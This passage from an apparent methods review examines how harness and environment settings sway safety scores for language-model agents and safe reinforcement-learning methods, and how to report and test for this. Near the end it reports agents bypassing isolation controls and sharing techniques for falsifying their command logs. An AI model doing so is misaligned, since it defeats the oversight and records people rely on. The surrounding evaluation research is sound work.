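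Finally, some figures describe average effects only, while others include interactions. The 5.2 ratio compares average effects only. The 7.80 ratio includes the interaction in both its numerator and denominator, as Wang and colleagues proved for any balanced grid. The interaction therefore moves the ratio closer to 1 but can't change which of the two is larger. In the grid of Zhang, Xu and colleagues, the average harness effects alone have about 30 times the variance of the average model effects. These results are compatible because no single ratio holds for all models, harnesses and tasks.

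### Small shares and close comparisons

A harness that raises every model's score by the same amount can't change their order, as long as they all run in it. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* makes this point in defence of comparisons under equal conditions. In the notation above, the expected gap between models A and B in harness $h$ is

$$(\alpha_A-\alpha_B)+(\gamma_{Ah}-\gamma_{Bh})$$

When both models run in the same harness, its average effect, $\beta_h$, cancels out of the comparison. The models' order differs between two harnesses if, in one of them, the interaction terms outweigh the average gap between the models. If that gap is small, a small interaction can reverse the order. If the models run in different harnesses, the average effects don't cancel, and they can reverse the order without any interaction.

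Adding two models with very different scores can make the interaction share almost disappear. Suppose four models have these attack success rates:

| Model | Harness 1 | Harness 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 14% |
| B | 14% | 10% |
| C | 50% | 50% |
| D | 90% | 90% |

The model share is 99.8%, the harness share is zero and the interaction share is 0.2%. Yet the safest model differs between the two harnesses, and a careful buyer would be choosing between A and B.

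*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found a large interaction between harness and model in public results on 500 software-repair tasks. Two harnesses, Agentless and EPAM's, ranked in opposite orders with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The gap between them shifted by 15.1 points, too much for chance to explain, so subtracting a fixed allowance for each harness would not give a reliable ranking of the models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) also found that the ranking of three models depended on the harness, but it used only 15 tasks per model-harness pair, so a single task changes a score by 6.7 points.

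*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that changing the harness can shift scores but roughly preserves rankings. It argues that on a hard enough benchmark, a harness can rarely lift a weak model above a much stronger one. It makes an exception for harnesses that developers tune for one family of models. The argument is convincing for models that are far apart in ability, but it gives little reason to trust the order of models with similar scores.

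### Inferring anything about safety

The task-success shares can't be used as safety shares, because a setting can affect the two in opposite directions. In the calculation and memory tasks of *MedicalHarness*, harnesses differed mainly in whether the agent delivered an answer. For the same model, the share of runs with an answer differed by up to 54 points between harnesses. On questions that every harness answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. A harness that often fails to finish would get a poor task score, but it might also get a low attack success rate because it stops harmful tasks halfway.

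A security check inside a task benchmark doesn't solve this. An earlier version of *Harness-Bench*, with 106 tasks, gave a run zero if the agent broke a security rule. Every harness averaged 100.0% on that check, so it couldn't distinguish between them. The current version labels 166 tasks as involving a safety boundary, but still reports task scores for them.

There is less direct evidence on safety. Bai and colleagues published attack success rates for four models in three harnesses, and the variance in those rates can be split the same four ways. The model accounts for about 65% of it, the harness for 18%, the interaction between them for 15% and repeated runs for 2%. Which model was safest still depended on the harness. Some of the harness's share may come from OpenClaw's lower thinking setting.

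Gringras attributes only 0.5% of the variance in safety outcomes to the harness, compared with 15.1% to the benchmark. The harness's share looks negligible because the total variance includes differences between individual answers, each either safe or unsafe. With about 74% of answers safe, the variance between answers is 0.74 × 0.26, or about 0.19. The variance between the four set-ups' average scores is only about 0.0009, around half a percent of that, even though map-reduce lowered the average by 7.3 points. The effect of the harness reached 47.5 points for DeepSeek on TruthfulQA.

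These two studies support treating a safety score as a property of a model and harness together. They don't establish how much of the variance in safety tests typically comes from the harness, since one covers only twelve model-harness pairs and the other uses simple harnesses and mostly multiple-choice questions. Where violations are rare, differences between repeated runs may account for more of the variance than either study suggests. In *MedicalHarness*, success was rarest in the data workflows, where no pair averaged above about 12% and differences between repeated runs accounted for more of the variance than the model did.

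## What reporting standards ask for and which cases they would catch

A safety score depends on both the agent and its test software, so a reader has to know the settings of both. Conferences, research groups and government institutes have published lists of what a report should contain. Most items on these lists are things authors choose, such as a learning rate. Few of the lists mention defaults set by a library or a model provider, though authors are more likely to overlook these.

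### Conference checklists

In 2019 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, made authors complete a Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist with every submission. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, print the form in full. For experimental results, authors had to indicate whether they included:

- all hyper-parameters (settings of the learning method that researchers fix before training), the ranges they considered and how they picked the final values;
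- the exact number of evaluation runs and a description of how they ran the experiments;
- a clear definition of the measure, with error bars;
- any data they excluded and any preprocessing;
- links to the code, with all its dependencies, and to the simulation environment.

The checklist has no separate item for frame skip, episode length or the cost rule. An author who considers frame skip part of the environment can omit it and still truthfully tick the box for hyper-parameters.

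NeurIPS now uses a longer form and rejects papers without review if they omit it. The version in the NeurIPS (2026) paper template has 16 questions, which authors answer with yes, no or not applicable and a justification of one or two sentences. One question covers all the training and test details that a reader needs to understand the results. Another covers open code, including the exact command and software environment. Authors should also state which experiments their scripts leave out and give the version of any existing code or dataset they use. Unlike the 2019 form, it has no question about how authors define their metrics.

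NeurIPS strongly encourages releasing code but does not require it. In its separate guidelines for completing the form, NeurIPS words the question on experimental details more narrowly, mentioning only training. That wording is poorly suited to a paper that tests a finished language model, because every relevant setting is a test setting.

Two other large AI conferences have similar forms. AAAI asks in its *Reproducibility Checklist* for a formal description of the metrics, the number of runs behind each result, and the final hyper-parameters of each algorithm in the experiments, including baselines. IJCAI also asks for the code in an appendix, the number and range of values tried for each hyper-parameter, and the criterion for choosing among them.

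### The decision problem and the harness

Castro's recommendations come closest to a standard for environment settings. Castro says authors should state how the software implements the decision problem's states, actions, starting states, rewards and transitions. They should also give the library versions, state and justify the length of the experiment, and say which environments they used for tuning and which for the final test, ideally with no overlap.

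Castro also recommends reporting both the training and evaluation discount factors, and using the same evaluation factor for every method in a comparison. The distinction matters for cost because an agent may train on discounted costs while the evaluator adds up undiscounted ones.

The appendix is the most useful part for anyone designing a record. It lists the default values of ten options in the Atari environment and nine in the wrappers of three libraries, whether or not researchers change them. One default ends an episode after 108,000 frames, which is 30 minutes of play at 60 frames per second, or 27,000 decisions at a frame skip of 4. Few authors set this limit themselves, so few would think to report it.

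For language-model agents, Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a Harness Card with seven groups of fields:

- **Execution:** the sandbox, file and network access, time limits and maximum number of steps.
- **Tools:** the list of tools, how the harness describes them to the model, and the format of error messages.
- **Context:** the size limit, the order of the material, and the rules for summarising, retrieving and remembering it.
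- **Scheduling:** the agent's loop, its stopping rule, and how it retries, delegates and returns to earlier states.
- **Observability:** the logs and traces that the harness keeps.
- **Verification:** how the harness reads the model's output and checks it.
- **Governance:** permissions, the handling of passwords, and the points where a person must approve an action.

Gertler and colleagues divide the harness into eight parts: planning, context and memory, tools, standing instructions, the sandbox, permissions, checks on the output, and the management of long runs. They separate the sandbox from permissions because each can fail while the other works. For example, an agent inside a working sandbox can still delete a user's files if its permissions allow it.

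Their main addition is a record of each run that contains the configuration at the start, every material change, and the state at the end. For each change, the record should give the old and new values, who requested and authorised it, how long it lasted and whether anyone reversed it. Some agents can edit their own tools, tests and permissions, so the harness at the end of a run may differ from the one described in the paper.

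Both proposals ask for too little information about the model itself. The Harness Card has no field for temperature or reasoning effort. For the model, Gertler and colleagues' mandatory fields include only the identifier and version, although their text says that a specification should also record the model's configuration.

### Guidance from government institutes

NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models, AI 800-2, titled *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). It was open for comment until 31 March. The practices are voluntary, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes. A separate NIST document, AI 800-3, covers the statistics of benchmark results and uses 22 models to demonstrate a way of splitting their variance.

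In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published more detailed guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Singapore. The guidance builds on the NIST draft and is written for outside evaluators. Under this guidance, evaluators should document and justify the temperature and related sampling settings, report reasoning effort alongside the results, and say whether the model's safeguards were on. They should also record the model version, the provider, the prompt templates, the scoring configuration and the commit hash, which identifies the exact version of the test software. The provider matters because two companies can serve the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision.

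Evaluators should keep full logs too, covering the model's inputs and outputs, its interactions with the environment, and the verdicts of any judge model.

These are the best fields for model settings in any of the standards, but the network wrote them for capability tests. It excludes tests of agents, of a model's propensity to behave in certain ways, and of safeguards, such as automated refusal tests. Attack tests on agents and tests of sycophancy therefore fall outside its scope. The network adds that many of the practices also apply to agents, and it refers evaluators to the NIST draft for more on harnesses and sandboxes.

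### Five cases

Five known cases give the standards a practical test:

- Two later papers ran the Safe SLAC baseline with an action repeat of 4 instead of 2.
- An Atari environment and a wrapper each skip four frames, so the agent acts once every 16.
- The software counts cost once per decision, however many of the repeated steps were unsafe.
- A harness sends no temperature to the provider, so the provider's default applies.
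- A map-reduce harness loses the answer options before its workers see the question.

In the table, "yes" means a specific field covers the setting, and "maybe" means a broader field covers it if the authors think to report it. "Code only" means a reader would have to find the setting in the released code, if any. A dash means the case is outside the standard's subject.

| Standard | Changed action repeat | Stacked frame skip | Cost per decision | Unset temperature | Lost answer options |
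|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 checklist | Maybe | Code only | Maybe | Maybe | Code only |
| NeurIPS 2026 checklist | Maybe | Code only | Code only | Maybe | Code only |
| AAAI and IJCAI checklists | Maybe | Code only | Maybe | Maybe | Code only |
| Castro's recommendations | Yes | Maybe | Maybe | – | – |
| Harness Card | – | – | – | No | Maybe |
| Eight-part specification | – | – | – | Maybe | Maybe |
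| International Network's guidance | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |

No standard covers all five cases, partly because some deal with reinforcement learning and others with language models. Even a "yes" needs some qualification.

Both papers disclosed the changed action repeat, but only in an appendix. None of the standards requires authors to list the differences between a baseline's settings and those in its original paper. One line per baseline, next to the results, would be enough to list them.

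A researcher could follow Castro in good faith and still fail to report the stacked frame skip. The appendix's tables of defaults list frame skip as an environment option but not as a wrapper option, so a researcher who copied them would write "4" once. The combined value appears in neither the environment's configuration nor the wrapper's. A better field would be the number of simulator steps per decision, which the researcher can count by running the environment.

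For the cost rule, a definition such as "average total cost per episode" satisfies the 2019 checklist and AAAI's form, but readers can't tell from it whether an unsafe decision that lasts four steps adds 4 or 1 to the total. Castro's recommendation to specify the reward function would resolve this if authors also applied it to cost, which Atari games don't have.

A reporting field for temperature helps only if it is filled in with a number. An evaluator who never set the temperature may write "default", and the provider may not publish its default or may change it later. The simplest solution is to send an explicit value with every request and record it.

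The lost answer options are harder to describe in a form. "Splits the question, delegates the parts and combines the answers" is an accurate entry for the Harness Card's field on delegation, but a reader would not guess from it that the workers can't see the options. The worker's prompt template or a log of the prompts each worker received would show this. Gringras found the fault by tracing individual runs. Evaluators who follow the guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science would have both the template and the log, provided that they log the calls inside the harness as well as the final answer, and that someone reads the logs.

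### How a complete form can leave out a setting

NeurIPS asks authors to describe the experimental setting in the main paper in enough detail for readers to make sense of the results. The full details can go in the code, an appendix or supplementary material, so "Yes, see appendix" is an acceptable answer to the question on experimental details. But in the same template, NeurIPS tells authors to treat the appendix as "optional reading" for reviewers.

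Zhang, Xu and colleagues provide a real example of a completed form that omits a setting. Their appendix contains a Harness Card for the most elaborate of their three harnesses, with an entry for each of the seven groups. It gives a limit of 50 steps, a timeout of 120 seconds per step, a context of 32,000 tokens, and three attempts after a failed tool call. A longer table lists more than twenty settings for all three harnesses. In a separate table of the models, the only generation setting listed is a maximum output of 4,096 tokens, which is the same for every model. The models ran in their providers' default configurations, according to the text.

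Answering the NeurIPS question with "yes, see appendix" would have seemed fully justified for this paper, but the appendix doesn't give the temperature. The omission matters little for the main comparison, because each model kept the same configuration in all three harnesses. It matters more for the comparison between models, which may have run at different temperatures. Temperature strongly affected one model in Bjarnason and colleagues' software-repair tests.

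An appendix can also contradict itself, as PIGDreamer's does about its baselines, and a form that records only whether the information exists won't reveal the contradiction.

Little is known about how accurate completed checklists are. Pineau and colleagues list this as an open question, but they did check one answer. About 40% of submissions in 2019 came with a statement that the authors had provided code, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of them. Some reviewers may have missed the link. Still, it is far easier to verify that a paper comes with code than that it lists every setting.

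### A record for one safety result

A more useful record would give the value of each setting during the run, regardless of its source. The table does this for one published result, the cost of Safe SLAC on PointGoal2, using the paper and Safety Gym's source code. The entries marked "library default" assume that nobody changed those options.

| Setting | Value in the run | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
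| Observation | Camera images | Authors |
| Simulator time step | 0.002 seconds | Robot's model file |
| Simulator steps per environment step | 10 | Library default |
| Action repeat | 2 | Authors |
| Simulator steps per decision | 20, or 0.04 seconds | Product of the two values above |
| Episode length | 1,000 environment steps, or 500 decisions | Library default |
| Noise added to actions | None | Library default |
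| Cost of one environment step | At most 1 | Library default |
| Cost of one decision | Sum over two environment steps: 0, 1 or 2 | Authors |
| Cost of one episode | Plain sum, without discounting | Safety Gym's measure |
| Cost limit | 25 per episode | Authors |
| Cost discount in training | 0.995 per decision | Authors |
| Training budget | 2 million environment steps, or 1 million decisions | Authors; unit inferred |
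| Seeds | 3 | Authors |
| Main comparison | LAMBDA's published result: 1 million steps, 5 runs, same limit and action repeat | Authors of both papers |
| Rate at which the cost penalty changes | Unresolved: 2 × 10⁻⁶ or 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Text and table disagree |
| Versions of Safety Gym, MuJoCo and the learning library | Unresolved: needs a version number or commit hash for each | List of packages installed for the run |

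Several of these lines would prevent a particular mistake. The line for simulator steps per decision would reveal a stacked frame skip. Anyone who reruns the method with an action repeat of 4 can see that one decision can now have a cost of up to 4, while the limit of 25 still applies to the summed cost. The line for the main comparison shows that the two methods had different amounts of training.

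For the two unresolved entries, a few lines of code that print all settings at the start of a run would have shown which penalty rate the agent used, and the same code could list the installed packages. Gertler and colleagues recommend generating records from the configuration because documents maintained by hand soon go out of date.

An equivalent record for a language-model agent would need to include the temperature and reasoning effort that the harness sent, the output limit, and every prompt template. It would also need the rule for scoring refusals, unreadable answers, and runs that hit a limit.

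### Objections

There is some evidence that long records go unread. Only 34% of NeurIPS reviewers in 2019 found the checklist answers useful for evaluating a paper. In Pineau and colleagues' survey, reviewers reported 5,298 times that authors had provided code, but said they had looked at it only 2,255 times (about 43%). Reviewers would probably make even less use of a hundred-line record than of the checklist or the code.

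If the papers on Safe SLAC and SafeDreamer had included records in a common format, a program could have compared them and shown reviewers only the lines that differed, including the action repeat, the cost limit and the length of the training sequences. *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2026), a study of research on search algorithms inspired by natural selection, found persistent gaps in reporting and concluded that automated tools can monitor them on a large scale. Such tools are better at finding missing entries than false ones, so they reduce reviewers' work but don't replace it.

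The strongest objection is that released code already contains everything, because in the table of cases, readers can often find in the code what the checklists miss. A record can't replace code that others can inspect.

But the code that authors release may not be the code they ran. The 2019 NeurIPS policy accepted reimplementations and programs that can't run without a commercial simulator or other software the authors couldn't share. A reimplementation in a newer library could use different defaults without anyone noticing. Even the original code doesn't contain a temperature the provider filled in, or a value from a private settings file on the researcher's machine. If the code names a library without a version, the library's defaults depend on when someone installs it.

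Pineau and colleagues also cite an attempt to reproduce results from 255 papers. It succeeded for 85% of the papers whose authors helped and 4% of those whose authors didn't respond. Authors who expected their results to hold up may have been more willing to help, so the gap may exaggerate how much their help mattered. But the gap is so large that the papers probably left out some of the necessary information.

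**Disclosure doesn't stop anyone from choosing a favourable setting.** Zhang, Xu and colleagues concede that disclosure alone may not prevent this. Suppose a developer tests one model in ten harnesses, the true attack success rate is the same in each, and each measured rate has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The lowest of the ten results will on average be about 4.6 points below the true rate by chance. If the developer reports only that result, readers could have a complete record of the harness and still not know that nine others were tested.

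Part of the answer is to disclose all the settings that were tried, as well as the one chosen. AAAI and IJCAI already ask authors for the number and range of values they tried for each hyper-parameter, and could extend this to environment settings. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators log discarded settings and why they were discarded, tune on one part of the data and report results on another. In the example, testing the winning harness on new data would remove the 4.6-point advantage, because it came from noise. But if the developer picked a harness in which the model really is safer than in the product people use, new data would only confirm the misleading figure.

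A developer could also hide that it searched through different settings, and no reporting form can prevent that. Evaluators can make this harder by fixing the settings before they see any results, which the network considers best practice.

Because harnesses are commercial secrets, Gertler and colleagues suggest that companies could publish a description without the source code or private prompts, and keep the originals for authorised auditors. A published hash, a short code calculated from a file, would let an auditor confirm that the company had not altered the file since. Public readers would still have to rely on the auditor to find a fault like the lost answer options, which was visible only in the prompts.

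Companies also need a reason to take part. None of the laws that Gertler and colleagues examined prescribes a common record for harnesses, though the EU's AI Act requires technical documentation and automatic logs for high-risk systems. The researchers see more promise in leaderboards that refuse entries without a record and in large customers that won't buy without one.

**The record may be wrong.** An agent that can change its own permissions may also be able to leave the change out of the log. In July 2026, OpenAI's models bypassed isolation controls during internal cybersecurity tests. Outside investigators later found that agents had shared techniques for making the log show commands other than the ones they had run. According to Gertler and colleagues, about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained such entries, all on a small scale. Gertler and colleagues therefore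 want harnesses to write these records somewhere the agent can't reach, and auditors to compare them with independent observations of the system. A simulated robot has no access to its own log, so an automatic printout of the settings is reliable enough for most reinforcement learning results.

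## How to test whether a safety comparison depends on its settings

A complete record lists the settings that produced a safety result, but it doesn't show whether the safer of two methods would still be safer under other settings. To find out, an experimenter has to do more runs or reanalyse the saved ones. Researchers have several ways to do this, some borrowed from psychology and clinical trials, and each can miss problems that another would catch.

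### Equal settings

The basic precaution is to run every method with the same frame skip, episode length, cost rule and test software, so that differences in those settings can't explain a gap in the scores. For language-model agents, Zhang, Xu and colleagues call this a locked-harness protocol, and point out that the resulting ranking holds only for the harness used.

Using the same settings for every method can still favour the one they were tuned for. Patterson and colleagues observe that researchers spend months adjusting their own algorithm and looking for environments where it does well, but do not do the same for the baseline. In their example, a simple new algorithm appeared much better than a freely available version of DQN on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. DQN's default hyperparameters suited a different problem, and its performance improved greatly once they tuned it for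 Lunar Lander. This example concerns return, but poor tuning could also worsen a baseline's safety cost.

The same applies to environment settings. Safe SLAC was run with an action repeat of 4, the same as SafeDreamer, but Safe SLAC's designers had used 2. Running both methods at both values would show whether the action repeat affected the comparison. Patterson and colleagues also advise testing a baseline in environments where its original paper showed that it works. They would rather risk giving the baseline a small advantage than overstate the advantage of the new method.

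Using the same values in two experiments doesn't always make their conditions equal, either. With the same discount factor per decision, an agent plans four times as many simulator steps ahead at a frame skip of 4 as it does without frame skip, so the discount has to change with the frame skip to keep the planning horizon the same.

If one seed controls all the randomness in a program, two methods with neural networks of different sizes draw different numbers of random values during setup, so they face different layouts even with the same seed. Patterson and colleagues recommend separate seeds for the agent and the environment. Both methods then get the same layouts, and the experimenter can calculate the difference in cost for each seed. If a hard set of layouts adds 10 to both costs, the difference stays the same, so fewer runs are enough to detect it.

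### Changing settings singly and together

The simplest way to test a shared setting is to change it, leave everything else alone and repeat the comparison. Doing this for each setting in turn shows which ones change the result. With six settings of two values each, an experimenter needs to run only seven combinations, the original and six variations, instead of all 64. But changing one setting at a time can't reveal an interaction, where the effect of one setting depends on the value of another.

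Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend a grid that varies both the model and the harness. The smallest valid version has two models and two harnesses, with the same tasks, stopping rules and evaluation script throughout. The harnesses must differ in a way that could plausibly affect the results, such as how they recover from errors.

The experimenter then counts ranking reversals by comparing each pair of models across each pair of harnesses. Three models form three pairs, as do three harnesses, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 chances for the order to change. Reversals should count only if the gap between the two models is larger than the noise in both harnesses, because nearly tied models will swap places by luck.

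Zhang, Xu and colleagues also suggest reporting partial eta-squared, which compares the interaction with the variation between repeated runs:

$$\eta_p^2=\frac{SS_{\text{interaction}}}{SS_{\text{interaction}}+SS_{\text{error}}}$$

Each $SS$ is a sum of squared differences. A large $\eta_p^2$ doesn't imply that the models' ranking reverses between harnesses, as the paper notes. Suppose model A has attack success rates of 10% and 12% in two harnesses, and model B has 50% and 80%. If each model is run twice in each harness, and each run is 1 point from the average for that model and harness, the $SS$ is 392 for the interaction and 8 for the repeated runs. $\eta_p^2$ is then 392/(392 + 8), or 98%, even though model A is safer in both harnesses. $\eta_p^2$ is also biased upwards in small grids.

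### A worked comparison with 80 runs

The numbers in this example are invented. An experimenter wants to know whether method A or method B produces safer robots, and suspects that frame skip and episode length affect the answer. She chooses frame skips of 1 and 4 and episode lengths of 500 and 1,000 simulator steps. With two methods, four combinations of settings and ten seeds, she needs 2 × 4 × 10 = 80 training runs.

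Every run lasts 10 million simulator steps, and the software adds up the cost of every simulator step. The limit is 25 unsafe steps per 1,000, or 12.5 per 500-step episode. Both methods use the same ten environment seeds, spaced 100,000 apart so that Safety Gym doesn't reuse one run's layouts in another. After training, each agent runs on 100 new test episodes.

| Frame skip | Episode length | Cost of A | Cost of B | A minus B | 95% interval |
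|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 16 | 22 | −6 | −8.9 to −3.1 |
| 4 | 500 | 19 | 23 | −4 | −6.9 to −1.1 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 17 | 22 | −5 | −7.9 to −2.1 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 31 | 23 | +8 | 5.1 to 10.9 |

Cost is the number of unsafe steps per 1,000 simulator steps. The intervals are calculated assuming that the difference between A and B has a standard deviation of 4 across seeds.

Method A is safer in the first three rows, but in the last row method B is safer and A breaks the limit. If the experimenter had started from the first row and changed one setting at a time, she would have tested only the first three rows, using 60 runs, and concluded that A was safer regardless of the settings. Adding the two separate effects predicts a difference of −6 + 2 + 1 = −3 in the last row. The actual difference is 11 higher than predicted, with a 95% interval of about 5.9 to 16.1 for that gap if the rows vary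 independently.

Averaging over the rows would hide the change in order and show only that A's average cost is 20.75 and B's is 22.5. The four combinations of settings form six pairs, and the order changes in three of them. All three include the last row, so a single combination of settings accounts for every reversal.

Checking four intervals also makes it more likely that at least one will exclude zero by chance. Patterson and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. Here it widens each interval to about 3.9 on either side. All four still exclude zero, though the second only narrowly.

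The experimenter could justifiably write: "Method A had the lower cost at a frame skip of 1 and in 500-step episodes. With a frame skip of 4 and 1,000-step episodes, method B had the lower cost and only B met the limit." She couldn't claim that A is safer in general or predict the result at a frame skip of 2 or with another robot. Someone whose robot will run with a frame skip of 4 and 1,000-step episodes should choose B.

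A standard deviation of 4 is optimistic, given how widely cost varied between seeds in Tetteh and Fleming's experiments. If the standard deviation of the differences were 12, the intervals would extend 8.6 on either side and all four would include zero. Restoring the original precision would take about 70 seeds per method in each row, or 560 runs in total.

### Whether to tune again after each change

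Method A might fail in the last row only because its hyperparameters suit a lower frame skip. The experimenter can keep each method's hyperparameters the same in all four rows, which shows what happens when someone adopts the method and changes only the settings. Alternatively, the experimenter can retune both methods in every row to show how well each can do under each combination of settings.

Tuning algorithms separately for each environment can hide failures. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning*, compared four algorithms in six small environments. When they tuned each algorithm separately for each environment, DeepQ looked reliable. When each algorithm had to use the same settings in all six, DeepQ did worse than random actions in two of them. The overall ranking didn't change, so a table of ranks would not have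 shown this failure. These results measure return, but needing to retune a method in every new setting is also a safety concern because each trial on a real robot can cause damage.

Suppose the experimenter tries ten candidate sets of hyperparameters with three seeds each, in all four rows and for both methods. That adds 10 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 240 runs. If she picks the best candidate separately for each row, each choice rests on three runs per candidate. If she picks one candidate for all four rows, that choice rests on twelve runs per candidate, so luck has less influence.

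Choosing hyperparameters from a few runs can be very unreliable. The same study ran every configuration 250 times to establish the true ranking of the four algorithms, then simulated 10,000 papers that used fewer runs. On Acrobot, a task with a swinging two-part arm, 47% of the simulated papers with three runs reported a wrong ranking. The share was still 22% with 30 runs, but fell to 1% with 100. On Cartpole, the share was only 7% with three runs.

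After choosing a candidate, the experimenter should repeat the comparison with new seeds, because the winner probably had some good luck. She should also make a second choice based on more than return, such as the highest return among candidates that meet the cost limit. The same 240 runs support both choices, so reporting both requires at most 80 more final runs. If A's failure disappears when she retunes it, users can avoid it by retuning too. If the failure persists, the method itself is more likely to be the cause, though she may also have tried too few candidates.

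### Many analyses of the same results

After the runs finish, an experimenter still has to decide which ones to exclude, how to count unreadable answers and how to average the results. A specification curve shows whether the conclusion depends on these choices. To make one, the experimenter lists the defensible options, repeats the analysis under many combinations of them, and plots the estimates from smallest to largest, showing the choices behind each. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) applied a closely related method from psychology, multiverse analysis, to a system for predicting public health care coverage. They found that evaluation choices could give the same model vastly different fairness scores.

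Gringras listed 29 choices in advance, covering scoring, statistics, data, the cleaning of answers and configuration. If each had only two options, there would be about 537 million combinations, so any practical curve covers a small part of them. The main curve has 18 specifications:

- all four benchmarks, or all except sycophancy, or all except XSTest and OR-Bench;
- all six models, or all except DeepSeek, or all except Opus;
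- unreadable answers counted as unsafe, or left out.

Map-reduce lowered the odds of a safe answer in all 18 specifications, to between 0.51 and 0.73 times the odds under direct prompting. A broader specification curve covered 384 combinations of nine choices, 256 of which included map-reduce. The odds fell in 249 of those 256, and the drop was statistically significant in 233.

The multi-agent harness had a less consistent effect. It slightly lowered the safety score in the main analysis but significantly improved it in 74.2% of the specifications in the broader curve. A reader who saw only one specification could conclude either that the harness reduces safety or that it improves it.

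These counts aren't independent confirmations, because every specification reuses the same answers. The curve also can't show the effect of anything that stayed fixed when the data were produced, such as frame skip. Its value also depends on which analyses it includes. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) argues that researchers should include only specifications whose causal assumptions someone is prepared to defend. It re-examined three well-known multiverse analyses from social science. In one, the result still looked fragile after this restriction. In another, the instability came from specifications that the assumptions didn't justify. In the third, the result no longer looked fragile.

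Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, rescored saved results from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools. Under the published method, Gemini 2.0 had an attack success rate of 20.8% and GPT-4o-mini had 27.2%. Among runs in which the agent completed the user's task, the rates were 32.0% and 19.7%, so GPT-4o-mini looked safer than Gemini 2.0. Claude 3.5 had the lowest rate under all five scoring methods they tried.

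Qin and Tong classed the conditional rate as disputed and reported it separately from their main analysis, in which all three models kept the same order. Reporting it separately is more informative than pooling every possible method, or calling the whole ranking fragile when the safest model never changed.

A specification curve won't catch a bug that affects every specification. In a side test of commercial agent frameworks, Gringras found a 48-point gap between two of them on factual questions. The scoring program searched for a single capital letter, so when an answer began "I can determine that", it counted the word "I" as a choice of option I. Correcting the bug reduced the gap to 15 points. Gringras found it by reading the answers next to their scores.

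### Registering the plan

An experimenter who tries several settings before deciding which comparison matters can unintentionally choose the most favourable one. Pre-registration makes such a choice visible because the experimenter files a dated plan with an independent archive before collecting data. The plan states the hypotheses, settings, safety metric, exclusions and statistical tests. In the worked example, it would name the four combinations, the cost rule and the seeds.

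Gringras registered the main study's plan with the Open Science Framework, a public archive. He predicted that no harness would change scores on TruthfulQA, but map-reduce lowered them sharply. Because the plan is on file, readers can see that this prediction failed and where the study departed from the plan. The study added a sixth model, changed the statistical model and ran 402 specifications in two curves instead of the planned 1,000 to 2,000 in one.

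A registered plan can still be a poor one. Gringras registered questions to test sycophancy, but they turned out to test factual knowledge about AI, so an addendum added new ones. In a later registration, Gringras promised a fresh sample of questions for a follow-up experiment, but all 600 questions used had appeared in the main study, and Gringras reported those results as descriptive only. Registration also doesn't make the chosen settings representative. If the worked example's plan had included only 500-step episodes, the experimenter could have followed it exactly and never seen method A fail.

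### Showing that a setting makes little difference

A finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that a setting doesn't matter, because a small or noisy experiment can produce it even when the effect is large. In Gringras's format test, scores on factual questions about AI were 1.0 point lower with free text than with multiple choice, a difference that was not significant. But the test had only ten such questions, and the 95% interval ran from −16 to +15 points, so the data were compatible with a large effect in either direction.

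An equivalence test assumes that there is a difference large enough to matter unless the data rule it out. The experimenter first states a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests, then checks whether the data rule out differences beyond the margin in both directions. At the standard 5% level, this means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

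Gringras set the margin at ±2 points, as the smallest difference likely to affect a deployment decision. The 90% interval was −1.19 to −0.30 for ReAct and −1.37 to −0.28 for the multi-agent harness. Both effects were statistically significant but equivalent to zero within the margin. Neither harness would have passed the equivalence test with a margin of 1 point, so researchers should fix the margin before seeing the results.

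Equivalence on average can hide differences between models. Under the multi-agent harness, GPT-5.2 lost 3.9 points and Llama 4 gained 3.8. Only four of the 12 combinations of harness and benchmark passed the equivalence test individually.

A margin set in percentage points can also be unsuitable for rare events. If changing a setting raised an attack success rate from 1.0% to 2.5%, the difference would be within a margin of 2 percentage points, yet successful attacks would be two and a half times as common. A ratio would be a better margin in that case.

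Small samples make equivalence hard to prove. Suppose the experimenter in the worked example had set a margin of 2.5 unsafe steps per 1,000. With ten seeds and a standard deviation of 4, the 90% interval extends 2.3 on either side of the observed difference, so she could demonstrate equivalence only if that difference was within 0.2 of zero. With five seeds, the interval extends 3.8 on either side, so she couldn't demonstrate equivalence even if the observed difference was zero.

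### Controls

An agent that does nothing is a simple control that can expose serious flaws in a benchmark. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined τ-bench, which scores customer-service agents on task performance rather than safety. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline doesn't allow to be changed, and an agent passes these if the database ends up unchanged. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%.

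Inactivity is even more of a problem for safety scores. An agent that never acts has an attack success rate of zero, and a robot that never moves usually stays within its cost limit. The inactive control shows how good a safety score an agent can get without doing the task, so researchers should report task performance alongside the safety score.

Another useful trivial agent is one that answers every request. It would score 75% on Gringras's refusal benchmark, because three quarters of the requests are harmless. The six real models averaged 74.5% under direct prompting. The overall score therefore can't distinguish a careful model from one with no safeguards, so readers need separate figures for harmful and harmless requests.

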